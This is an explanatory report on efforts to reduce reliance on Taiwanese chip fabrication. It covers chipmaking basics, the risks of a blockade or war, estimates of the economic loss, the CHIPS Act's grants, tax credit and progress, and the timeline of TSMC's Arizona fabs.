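# Reducing dependence on Taiwanese chip fabrication: subsidies, tariffs, export controls and their results so far

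## Why advanced chips come from Taiwan, and what a cutoff would mean

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, the processors that run smartphones, servers and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all of Taiwan's share. China claims the island as its territory and might blockade or invade it. The United States, Japan and the European Union have therefore tried to bring more chip production home with grants and tax credits. The United States has also used tariffs and taken a government stake in the chipmaker Intel for the same purpose. Separately, it has used export controls to limit the chips and chipmaking tools that China can buy.

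### From design to finished chip

A chip is a set of miniature electronic circuits layered on a piece of silicon. Engineers first design the circuits, using specialised software and licensed ready-made blocks for common functions. Designing a new processor for a flagship smartphone takes hundreds of engineers several years and can cost more than $1 billion, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association.

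The design then goes to a fab, a factory that prints circuits on thin discs of pure silicon called wafers. Machines coat the wafer with insulating or conducting material and then with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned glass plate onto the photoresist, and a chemical wash removes the parts that the light has struck. Gases or liquids etch the bare areas underneath, and bombarding them with ions changes their electrical properties. The fab repeats this cycle hundreds of times to build up the layers, and lays down the metal links between transistors in much the same way. A wafer goes through 400 to 1,400 steps, which take about 12 weeks on average and up to 20 for advanced processes. A finished wafer may hold a hundred large processors or hundreds of thousands of simple chips.

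Another factory slices the wafer into individual chips, encases each one in a protective package and tests it. For most chips, this work is comparatively cheap and depends more on labour than on machinery. AI processors need advanced packaging, a much harder process that joins processor and memory closely enough to work as one part.

Chipmakers call each generation of fabrication process a "node" and name it with a number in nanometres (nm). The number once referred to the size of part of the transistor, but for recent nodes it doesn't measure anything, and the OECD, in *The chip landscape*, attributes the names partly to marketing. A lower number still generally means more transistors in the same area and a more powerful chip. Nodes of 5 nm and below require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses machines from the Dutch company ASML. The US Commerce Department defines "leading-edge"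 logic as 5 nm or smaller, while "advanced" often means below 10 nm, as in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024).

### Why fabrication gathered on one island

In the late 1980s and 1990s, Taiwanese firms pioneered the foundry model, in which a company makes chips to other firms' designs. The model suited American chip companies because they could keep the design work, which has the highest margins, and stop paying for factories. As a result, firms such as Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm design the most advanced chips but depend on a foundry to make them, according to Huang's *Onshoring Semiconductor Production*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations.

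The price of a fab had the same effect. Varas and colleagues put it at up to $20 billion for advanced logic, more than a new aircraft carrier, and at $30 billion to $40 billion including ten years of running costs. An owner recovers that money only by keeping the machines busy, which is easier with orders from dozens of customers than with one company's own products. Several chipmakers stopped pursuing the most advanced processes, and by 2023, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), only TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel could make logic below 10 nm on a commercial scale. United Microelectronics, Taiwan's second foundry, and GlobalFoundries of the United States had chosen not to.

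High volume also helps a foundry improve its process. When a process is new, many of the chips on each wafer fail. Engineers raise the yield, the proportion that work, by tracing faults across thousands of wafers and adjusting the steps that caused them, so the foundry with the most orders tends to improve fastest and then attract still more orders. TSMC sold $122.5 billion of chips in 2025, against $12.6 billion for Samsung, its nearest rival, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported that TSMC has set a target of 165,000 wafers a month for its 3 nm process alone. That equals the output of about five advanced logic fabs of the average size the OECD found. TSMC's lead in technology is less secure than its lead in volume. Intel and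 Samsung both brought 2 nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) did not expect TSMC's first until the third quarter.

Public money helped start Taiwan's chip industry. The government chose semiconductors as a key industry in 1974, set up research laboratories and industrial parks, and gave tax credits that could cover as much as 35 percent of a fab's capital expenses. In 2021 Varas and colleagues estimated that Taiwanese incentives were still worth 25 to 30 percent of the ten-year cost of a fab, against 10 to 15 percent in the United States and Europe. They calculated that a fab in the United States cost 25 to 50 percent more over ten years than one in Asia, and that incentives accounted for 40 to 70 percent of the difference. The estimate comes from an interested party, since the Semiconductor Industry Association was arguing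 at the time for a $50 billion American incentive programme. Even by this estimate, a good part of the difference came from other causes, including wages, construction and utilities.

Taiwan also benefits from a concentration of suppliers and skilled workers, whose value is hard to capture in a budget. Huang credits the suppliers that have grown up around TSMC's fabs with lowering its costs and letting it repair and upgrade equipment quickly. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, stress that a fab cannot run at scale without a steady supply of workers who have specialised skills and are used to cleanrooms. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, finds that even with subsidies, a US fab for older nodes costs roughly 10 percent more to build than a Taiwanese one and up to 35 percent more to operate. If advanced fabs follow the same pattern,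 construction grants address the smaller of these two cost gaps.

The US share of world wafer fabrication fell from 37 percent in 1990 to less than 10 percent in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. The department blames foreign industrial policies. Huang's account gives as much weight to American companies' choice to specialise in design. These percentages cover all kinds of chips, from power switches to processors, so they are a poor measure of the US position in advanced logic. By the OECD's count, the United States had the second-largest capacity below 20 nm in September 2025, at 0.84 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, compared with Taiwan's 1.55 million. The United States had no capacity below 10 nm as recently as 2022.

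### Taiwan's share of advanced logic

The newest estimate of Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips is 62 percent, based on 2024 production capacity (Bloomberg Economics, 2026).

Politicians and journalists more often quote 92 percent. That figure comes from Varas and colleagues, who measured Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in 2019. South Korea had the other 8 percent. These processes were new at the time and made up only 2 percent of all chipmaking capacity. The full *Emerging Resilience* study (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) used the same 10 nm threshold and put Taiwan's share at 69 percent and South Korea's at 31 percent in 2022. It forecast 47 percent for Taiwan in 2032.

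TSMC still makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). This is compatible with Bloomberg Economics' figure of 62 percent, which measures factory capacity by location and includes Samsung's lines in South Korea, because AI chip designers send almost all their orders to TSMC. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), written by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, puts the island's share of world foundry revenue at over 78 percent. That measure covers old nodes as well as new ones but excludes chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. The DW figure is the relevant one for a buyer of AI processors, while 62 percent is a better guide for the world economy as a whole.

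### How a cutoff could happen

Taiwan's fabs depend heavily on imports. The island buys most of its energy abroad. Chip fabrication can require up to 300 materials, many of them from Japanese, American or European companies, and more than 50 types of machine. A single EUV machine contains about 100,000 parts from over 5,000 suppliers. Cutting Taiwan off from these supplies could therefore stop production even if the fabs were undamaged.

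An invasion would probably also do damage. Bloomberg Economics expects that it would begin with missile strikes and cyberattacks. Taiwan is crowded and many military targets are near industrial ones, so even precise missiles might hit fabs. The attackers could cut electricity, water and undersea cables, and engineers might refuse to work under fire. Much of the industry is in Hsinchu, next to the beaches best suited to a landing.

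In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would try to turn back all or most traffic. Chips could not leave, and fuel, chemicals and spare parts could not arrive. In a customs quarantine, a milder version, the Chinese government would declare that its officers must inspect cargo to and from Taiwan, and would send the coast guard to enforce the rule while the navy waited nearby. Aircraft might first have to land in China for inspection. The inspectors could choose which vessels to stop, so chip shipments might fall without stopping entirely, and foreign governments would find it harder to decide whether China had committed an act of war.

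Sabotage could cause a cutoff without a blockade. Hackers could attack the power grid, or ships could cut the cables that link Taiwan to the rest of the world. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *Costly Conflict* lists a limited attack on infrastructure among China's options, alongside blockade and invasion, and warns that any of them could escalate. Huang also points to earthquakes, typhoons and droughts as possible causes of a cutoff. Droughts have already forced Taiwan to ration water.

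If a crisis left the fabs idle for lack of materials, Bloomberg Economics expects that exports would take months to restart after it ended. That fits the 12 to 20 weeks that a new wafer spends in production. Even if China captured the fabs intact or took control of Taiwan's chip industry by agreement, supply to the West would not be guaranteed, because Washington might extend its export controls to the island.

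### Estimates of the economic loss

The best-known estimate of the cost of a war over Taiwan is $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output. Bloomberg Economics published it in January 2024, in an analysis available in full as The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, and raised it to $10.6 trillion in February 2026. The estimate combines the effects of missing chips, disrupted trade and falling financial markets over one year. An older estimate comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which the Semiconductor Industry Association hired in 2022 to study the loss of Taiwanese chips. That report is confidential, but Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, disclosed its main results in February 2026.

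| Scenario | World | United States | China | Taiwan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, 2024 estimate | 10.2% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 40% | The Day |
| Year-long blockade, 2024 estimate | 5% | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | The Day |
| War, 2026 estimate | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% | Bloomberg Economics |
| Year-long blockade, 2026 estimate | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% | Bloomberg Economics |
| Loss of Taiwanese chips, McKinsey 2022 | not reported | 11% | 16% | not reported | Mickle |

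*Estimated fall in gross domestic product (GDP); the Bloomberg Economics figures are for the first year.*

These results depend heavily on assumptions. Bloomberg Economics treats chips as a "golden screw", a part without which the production line stops, so output falls in step with chip supply. In the 2026 blockade scenario, production of smartphones and other advanced electronics drops by 60 percent, and production of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, trade between the United States and China falls to zero, American allies impose 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. The economists took the 40 percent loss for Taiwan from other modern wars, not from the model.

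The real loss could be smaller, because companies hold stocks, redesign products and find other suppliers. Bloomberg Economics itself also thinks a war of a few months is more plausible than one of a year, and expects a blockade to end well before twelve months. The loss could also be larger. If every industry that uses chips stopped entirely, a war would reduce global GDP by more than 15 percent, and a collapse in AI investment could add to the loss. Estimates of how long inventories would last differ too. Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks of a blockade, whereas McKinsey thought many of the largest US technology companies could carry on for several months. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* quotes researchers at the Rhodium Group, who point out that crucial data on the chip supply chain are not public.

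The $10 trillion figure is too high for judging efforts to move production, because much of that loss would follow from any war between the United States and China, wherever the fabs were. The blockade estimate, roughly half as large, is closer to the cost of losing the chips, although it also includes a trade war with 50 percent tariffs between the two countries. Chips are still the largest single source of losses for the economies most exposed to them. Of the 23 percent of GDP that South Korea would lose in a war, 15.5 points would come from semiconductors, 6 from trade and 1.5 from finance, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*.

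### Warnings that chip buyers set aside

American officials repeatedly warned the industry in private about the danger. Mickle, drawing largely on unnamed participants, describes a classified White House briefing for semiconductor executives in the autumn of 2021. The executives were doubtful, because much of what they heard had already appeared in the press and they could not see why China's leader, Xi Jinping, would wreck his own economy to take the island. Russia's invasion of Ukraine a few months later weakened that argument, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told them so.

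In July 2023 the directors of the CIA and of national intelligence briefed the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. They said China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. Tim Cook of Apple told officials afterwards that he slept "with one eye open". Yet the companies placed no significant new orders for American-made chips, according to six people close to the industry.

Chip buyers had commercial reasons for relying on Taiwan. Chips from American fabs cost over 25 percent more, TSMC's American plants were a generation behind its Taiwanese ones, and few buyers trusted Intel or Samsung to match TSMC. A company that paid extra for safety would also have been at a disadvantage to rivals that did not. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey summed up the executives' thinking as "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed". Foundries, in turn, would not build American fabs without customers.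 In January 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos of "an economic apocalypse" if Taiwan's chip production were lost.

### How likely, and how much

Warnings of this kind conflate how likely a conflict is with how much chip supply the world would lose in one. These two questions need different evidence.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a conflict over Taiwan is. Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate in March 2021 that the threat could materialise within six years. Many defence planners doubt that China could move so soon, and Xi told President Biden in 2023 that talk of readiness by 2027 was mistaken. Bloomberg Economics, looking five years ahead, rates the likelihood of war as "low", that of a full blockade as "very low" and that of heightened tension as "medium". These are judgements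 about the intentions of a few leaders and the strength of several armed forces, so data on the number of fabs can do little to improve them.

The second question is easier to answer. The answer depends on how many wafers a month fabs outside Taiwan can produce at each node, whose designs they can make, and whether the later production steps can also be done without Taiwan. A new fab in Arizona or Japan directly affects the answer.

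The expected loss from a conflict is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A programme that halved the damage but doubled the probability would leave the expected loss unchanged. Some people in Taiwan and elsewhere fear that reducing dependence on Taiwanese chips could make a conflict more likely, because they think the world's need for those chips, the "silicon shield", protects the island from attack.

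## The US CHIPS Act: what was funded and what has been finished

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, after a worldwide chip shortage showed how heavily American industry relied on foreign fabs. The act appropriated $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department awards the factory money as grants and loans. Companies can also claim a tax credit on what they spend, and for a large fab the credit is usually worth more than the grant.

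### How the grants work

Commerce began taking applications for fabs in February 2023. It signed preliminary terms with applicants that it thought likely to succeed, examined their plans and finances, and then negotiated final awards. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) dates the first preliminary terms to December 2023 and the first final award to September 2024, two years after the Act. Commerce announced the next 18 awards between 15 November 2024 and 17 January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

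| Recipient | Preliminary terms | Final award | Maximum grants and loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | April 2024 | November 2024 | $11.6 billion |
| Intel | March 2024 | November 2024 | $7.9 billion |
| Micron | April 2024 | December 2024 | $6.4 billion |
| Samsung | April 2024 | December 2024 | $4.7 billion |
| Texas Instruments | August 2024 | December 2024 | $1.6 billion |
| GlobalFoundries | February 2024 | November 2024 | $1.6 billion |
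| SK hynix | August 2024 | December 2024 | $1.0 billion |
| Twelve others | December 2023 to November 2024 | September 2024 to January 2025 | $1.7 billion |

*The first 19 recipients, from Congressional Research Service data. Micron's total includes $275 million that Commerce added in June 2025.*

Four companies hold 84 percent of this money. About 59 percent of the grant funding went to leading-edge logic chips, where dependence on Taiwan is greatest, and about 20 percent went to leading-edge memory chips.

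Each project has its own milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. The company pays for the work first, and the Commerce Department releases an instalment once the company proves it has reached a milestone. The grant therefore reimburses part of the company's spending, and the government loses little if a project stalls early.

Each milestone has an anticipated date and a due date, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress. The anticipated date is a target that a company can miss and still be paid, but a company that misses the due date forfeits the instalment. Each project also has a clawback date. If the company has not finished the project by then, Commerce may demand the return of money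 it has already paid.

Companies that receive CHIPS Act awards also agree not to materially expand their chipmaking capacity in China for ten years, and may have to repay the full award if they do. The law makes exceptions for older chips, which for logic means 28 nm and above. Existing plants can keep making these chips, and companies can add capacity for them if it mainly serves the Chinese market. The limits matter most to TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, which all run fabs in China.

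Commerce also tried to avoid paying more than a project needed. Under "upside-sharing" agreements, which covered 27 of the first 40 projects, a company whose profits run far above its forecast must share some of them with the government. Commerce wanted to stop applicants from understating their likely profits to win a larger grant, and did not expect to collect much from the agreements. By April 2026 it had dropped them for two projects and revised the terms for another.

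### The tax credit and its deadline

The tax credit refunds part of the cost of building and equipping a factory that makes chips or chipmaking machines. The rate was originally 25 percent. In 2025 Congress raised it to 35 percent for property that comes into use after that year (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). Companies do not have to compete for the credit, and no official judges the merit of their projects.

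Samsung planned to invest $37 billion in its Texas project, and its grant of about $4.7 billion would cover 12.8 percent of that. The tax credit would be worth about $13 billion if all the spending qualified at the 35 percent rate. Commerce took the expected credit into account when it set the size of each grant. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the programme, calls the credit more important than the grants and loans, although it gets less attention.

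Plants qualify for the credit only if their construction begins by 31 December 2026. A company that meets this deadline can generally claim the credit on equipment it installs years later, so the deadline affects new projects far more than those already under way.

Congress had not extended the tax credit's deadline by 27 November 2026, according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026), an article from the South Korean news site iNews24. On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona had introduced a bill to extend it by five years. Samsung's and TSMC's main American sites are in their states. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, whose Republican chairman and senior Democrat had jointly called for an extension in August. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wants the credit to run until 2032. He argues that a long guarantee would attract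 more new plants than a higher rate for a short time, because choosing a site, obtaining permits and building a fab take years.

Others want the credit to lapse. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) describes it as a subsidy for data centres and the AI boom. OpenAI asked the government in October 2025 to extend the credit to data centres and parts for the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), an opinion article opposed to the idea.

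### What recipients had finished by 2026

GAO's audit, published on 6 August 2026, covers awards up to 15 July but payments and milestones only up to April. By July, Commerce had awarded $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects, or 89 percent of the money available after Congress set aside $3.5 billion for a separate military programme. Of these projects, 33 involve making chips, 11 involve materials and nine involve packaging or testing, with some in more than one group.

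By April, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent of the $31.2 billion in grants it had awarded. That share overstates the programme's progress. It includes Intel's entire award of $7.865 billion, which was paid in full because Commerce released the company from its remaining milestones in August 2025 in exchange for shares. The other recipients had drawn about $5.2 billion of their $23.3 billion, or 22 percent. Some lag is normal when companies must build before they are paid, but 22 percent is the better guide to how much of the promised work these recipients had done.

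Excluding Intel, 11 companies had completed 24 milestones. They finished nine by the anticipated date and 11 after it, and the other four had no anticipated date. No company missed a due date, although four of the completed milestones did not have one. Another 125 milestones were still in progress, including nine past their anticipated dates, and Commerce was reviewing claims for five more. Recipients had completed about one milestone in six. Some of the completed milestones were early stages of construction, so the count does not measure how many fabs were producing chips. When GAO first reported on the programme, in December 2025, one of the 40 projects was complete, according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

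The companies expect to finish most of their projects in 2028 or later:

| Year | Projects due to finish | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 6% |
| 2026 | 3 | 14% |
| 2027 | 5 | 28% |
| 2028 | 13 | 64% |
| 2029 | 7 | 83% |
| 2030 | 3 | 92% |
| 2031 | 2 | 97% |
| 2033 | 1 | 100% |

*Anticipated completion dates for 36 projects as of April 2026, from GAO. The count omits Intel's six projects, which no longer have such dates, and seven projects that Commerce funded after April.*

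This timetable is probably optimistic, since companies were late in reaching more than half of the milestones that had target dates. One recipient has already delayed two projects by two years. It told GAO it did this to make room for a new project elsewhere that could start sooner, so a delay to one plant does not always mean a delay in total supply.

The Congressional Research Service found that some companies delayed projects while they waited for federal money, and others did so because they could not find enough skilled workers or customers. Micron moved the opening of its first fab in Clay, New York, from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. The local county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies. Micron also needed an environmental review because it planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetland. Congress had exempted some CHIPS-funded projects from such reviews, but the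 exemption did not cover Micron's plan.

Some smaller applicants are still waiting for a decision. In June 2026, 12 companies had preliminary terms but no final award, and all had been waiting for more than a year. Bosch and Powerex received final awards by mid-July. The other ten had preliminary offers worth about $1.3 billion in total, more than half of it for Wolfspeed.

GAO also found that Commerce had not documented how it monitors its fraud controls and had not considered audits to recover overpayments, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program*.

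### Cancelled research and the turn to minerals

The $11 billion for research was meant to help American companies develop future chips and manufacturing methods. Commerce has cancelled about $7.8 billion in awards from this money, including $7.4 billion for Natcast, a non-profit that the Biden administration had chosen to run a National Semiconductor Technology Center. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and universities as members. It planned a site in New York for research on EUV lithography and one in Arizona where companies could test new materials and devices before full-scale production.

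In August 2025 Commerce declared the Natcast award void. Justice Department lawyers, reversing their earlier advice, had advised that Commerce broke the law when it set up a private corporation to do a government agency's work. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but lost $64.1 million to closing costs such as leases.

Commerce later ended a $285 million award for an institute that would have built computer models of chip production lines, and a $100 million award for advanced packaging. GAO found that Commerce had spent $506.8 million of the $11 billion, with about two-thirds of that spending going to the government's own laboratory research. Commerce now plans to run the technology centre itself. GAO estimates that the change of course wasted at least two years of planning. It also found no detailed plan for meeting the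 law's requirements, and Commerce agreed to produce one. These cuts have little effect on chip supply in the next few years, because the centre was not going to mass-produce chips. They could matter more in the 2030s, if American companies need foreign research centres to develop new processes.

Of the nine factory projects that Commerce funded between August 2025 and July 2026, seven are for minerals, metals and magnets. USA Rare Earth has five of these, including a mine and processing plant in Texas, with $277 million in grants and a $1.3 billion loan. The other two projects, at Bosch and Powerex, are for power semiconductors, which control electric current. None of the nine will make advanced logic chips. A secure supply of minerals may be worth having, but it would not replace processors made in Taiwan.

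Commerce has also begun to ask for shares in the companies it supports. USA Rare Earth gave it equity worth as much as its grant, and warrants (rights to buy shares later) in return for the loan. Commerce will also receive equity from three companies to which it awarded $900 million of the research money. One of them, xLight, is developing a new light source for EUV lithography. Taxpayers can profit from such deals if the companies do well. But a company that gives up shares worth as much as its grant is selling part of itself, so the grant does less to offset the higher cost of building in America.

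### Did the subsidies cause the investment?

According to 박's article, companies have announced more than 160 chip projects in 30 American states since the Act took effect, with over $825 billion in planned private spending. Some of these projects may never be carried out. Companies might also have built some of the plants without the Act, and no published study appears to have measured how many.

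The best evidence that the Act had an effect is about jobs. In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) compared counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech industries. They also compared counties with fabs, the main target of the grants, with counties whose chip facilities did other work. If employment in each pair of groups would have changed at the same pace without the Act, the difference in job growth between them measures the Act's effect.

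Erten and colleagues estimate a gain of 110 jobs per county from the first comparison and 180 from the second. Nationally, that suggests 15,000 to 16,000 additional jobs in the chip industry and another 15,000 to 30,000 in related industries. Construction employment also rose, but the evidence on total employment and output in these counties was mixed. The gains in chip jobs may not have lasted. Chip employment stayed between about 200,000 and 205,000 through most of 2024 and then fell to about 190,000 by early 2025, according to *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act*, NBER's summary of the research.

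The researchers found that hiring picked up as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the Act. This bears on the common objection that companies announced some of the subsidised fabs before the Act became law. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in New York State in July 2021, and Samsung announced its Taylor fab in Texas that November. If both were already counting on federal money, their early announcements do not show that they could have built the fabs without it. Local media reported in January 2022 that GlobalFoundries was waiting for the Act to pass before submitting construction plans. TSMC later gave uncertainty over subsidies as one reason for delaying its second Arizona fab.

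The study's findings are still open to doubt. The 2021 chip shortage gave manufacturers reasons to hire apart from the subsidies, and these would have been strongest in counties with fabs. A subsidy can also lead a company to hire sooner without building anything extra in the long run.

President Trump and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, argue that tariffs have done more than grants. In a speech excerpted on the Commerce Department's *Semiconductors* page, Lutnick said that the Biden administration had paid TSMC about 10 percent of the cost of a $65 billion investment, and credited Trump with the company's larger plans. TSMC raised its commitment to $165 billion in March 2025 and later to $265 billion. The first increase brought the grant's share of the investment below 4 percent, the level Lutnick had called "more appropriate".

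TSMC's expansion is good evidence that a company will promise more without a proportionately larger grant. It is much weaker evidence that subsidies are unnecessary, because the new fabs can still earn the 35 percent tax credit if construction starts in time. Demand for AI chips also surged over the same period, and a TSMC executive cited it as the reason for speeding up work in Arizona.

The size of the credit also suggests that it could change a company's decision. On a $20 billion fab, a 35 percent credit would be worth up to $7 billion. Varas and colleagues estimated that such a fab costs $30 billion to $40 billion over ten years. Seven billion dollars is roughly a fifth of that, about enough to offset America's cost disadvantage at the low end of their estimate. A grant of 4 to 13 percent of the investment would seldom be enough by itself.

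Critics also doubt that officials can choose projects well. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* quotes another think tank's argument that officials cannot know which projects deserve money without market prices and profits to guide them. GAO's list of criteria for fab grants gives this concern some support, because it has no separate test of whether a project needed the subsidy, while the list for materials and equipment projects does. The tax credit does not require officials to choose between projects, but it also pays companies for plants they would have built anyway.

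The subsidies probably brought some construction forward and made American sites more competitive, and the credit probably did more than the grants. If Congress lets the credit lapse, the number of fabs companies start in 2027 will be a further test, though an imperfect one, because companies that rush to break ground before the deadline will exaggerate the later drop.

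## TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the largest attempt so far to make Taiwan's most advanced chips in another country. One fab there has produced 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. TSMC is installing machines in a second and has begun construction on three more.

### How $12 billion became $265 billion

TSMC announced the project in May 2020 as a $12 billion investment. In December 2022 it said it had started a second fab, bringing the cost to about $40 billion (TSMC, 2022, *TSMC Announces Updates for TSMC Arizona*). By November 2024, when the Commerce Department finalised a $6.6 billion grant, the plan had grown to three fabs and $65 billion. TSMC promised another $100 billion in March 2025, for a total of six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. It added another $100 billion on 16 July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion. The grant has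 stayed the same and now equals 2.5 percent of the planned investment.

TSMC has been vague about what the latest $100 billion will buy. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes four more fabs for chips of 2 nm or below. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the CHIPS Act programme, counts four more "facilities", for a total of 12 chip and packaging plants. TSMC's project page mentions "several more" fabs as well as packaging plants. The earlier plan had eight plants, so at least one of the four new ones is probably for packaging. The final number of fabs is unsettled.

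The timing is also undecided. TSMC said in July that it would depend on the market and customers' demand, according to the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. In October C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said the company would build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six in all other countries combined, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's results call. On that schedule, many of the 12 Arizona plants would be built later. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment worldwide in 2026, so the Arizona pledge equals more than four years of its total investment at that rate.

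TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. Wei said at the ceremony that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July and that the total was still $265 billion, according to KSEV Radio's *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by $365 billion and repeated it in a release the next day (EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026)). TSMC's figure is the right one, because the money is its own and the Commerce Department had given the same total in July.

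### The fabs and their dates

The Arizona fabs use, or will use, several generations of TSMC's technology. N4, N3 and N2 are its 4 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm processes, while A16 and A14 are the generations after N2.

| Fab | Process | Construction began | Building finished | First machines | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | April 2021 | July 2022 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | By December 2022 | April 2025 | Late 2026 | Target: third quarter of 2027 |
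| Third | N2, A16 | April 2025 | Not yet | Planned for September 2027 | Target: by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2, A16 | April 2026 (early work) | Not yet | No date | No date |
| Fifth | Not announced | December 2026 | Not yet | No date | No date |

*Status on 5 December 2026. A sixth fab is planned.*

Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*, an entry in a commercial database, gives the dates for the first fab's construction. When the first machines arrived in December 2022, TSMC was promising production in 2024. It later postponed the start to 2025, and NIST's page on the grant gives the first half of that year. But according to TSMC, high-volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, so the fab met the earlier date.

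TSMC first promised 3 nm production at its second fab in 2026, but had delayed it to 2028 by the time it won the grant. In January 2026 Wei brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged the company to hurry, Focus Taiwan reported. By October he expected production to start in the third quarter of 2027.

TSMC broke ground on the third fab in April 2025 (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab*, 2025). In October 2025, Wei said TSMC would bring 2 nm production to Arizona sooner than planned, but the official target is still the end of the decade. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first machines would arrive in September 2027. Volume production would then start in late 2029 if it takes two more years, as it did at the first fab, but could start in autumn 2028 if it takes only about a year,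 as TSMC expects at the second.

The fourth fab will also make N2 and A16 chips, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates 2nd Arizona Fab Production; Ramp-Up Schedules for Japan, Germany Undisclosed* (2025). TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that early construction had begun (Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026)). It has given no production date for the fifth fab. The December groundbreaking came 27 days before the deadline for starting construction under the 35 percent federal tax credit. The deadline was a good reason to break ground before January, but TSMC has not said it was the reason, and a ceremony alone does not determine when construction begins for tax purposes.

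Even if TSMC meets these dates, Arizona will stay years behind Taiwan. TSMC began making N2 chips in volume in Taiwan in late 2025, and Arizona will probably follow three or four years later. A14 should reach volume production in 2028, but TSMC has not said when it will bring the process to Phoenix. Taiwan's government also limits how soon the company can take its newest processes abroad.

### From finished building to finished chips

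TSMC finished the first fab's structure 27 to 29 months before volume production began. The second fab's schedule has almost exactly the same gap, from April 2025 to the third quarter of 2027. Most of the work that determines whether a fab can supply chips comes after the groundbreakings and finished buildings that politicians tend to celebrate.

The building first has to become a working cleanroom. Engineers check that its temperature, pressure and humidity are stable before they bring in the production machines, according to 3DTested's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. Most machines take hours or days to install and tune, but lithography machines take much longer. Getting the first group of machines to work together then takes months.

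Next, engineers run test wafers to raise the yield. Each wafer takes months to make, so the engineers may wait that long to learn how a change to an early step affects the finished chip. The foundry can shorten this stage by copying settings from a fab that already runs the same process, which is one advantage of sending N4 and N3 to Arizona after years of production in Taiwan.

Customers must also qualify their own designs on the new line by testing sample chips made there before they place large orders. The chip designer AMD (2026) reports that it and TSMC have done this for its fifth-generation EPYC server processors at the Arizona fab. The fab can raise output for a customer only after qualification, and it does so gradually as more machines come into use.

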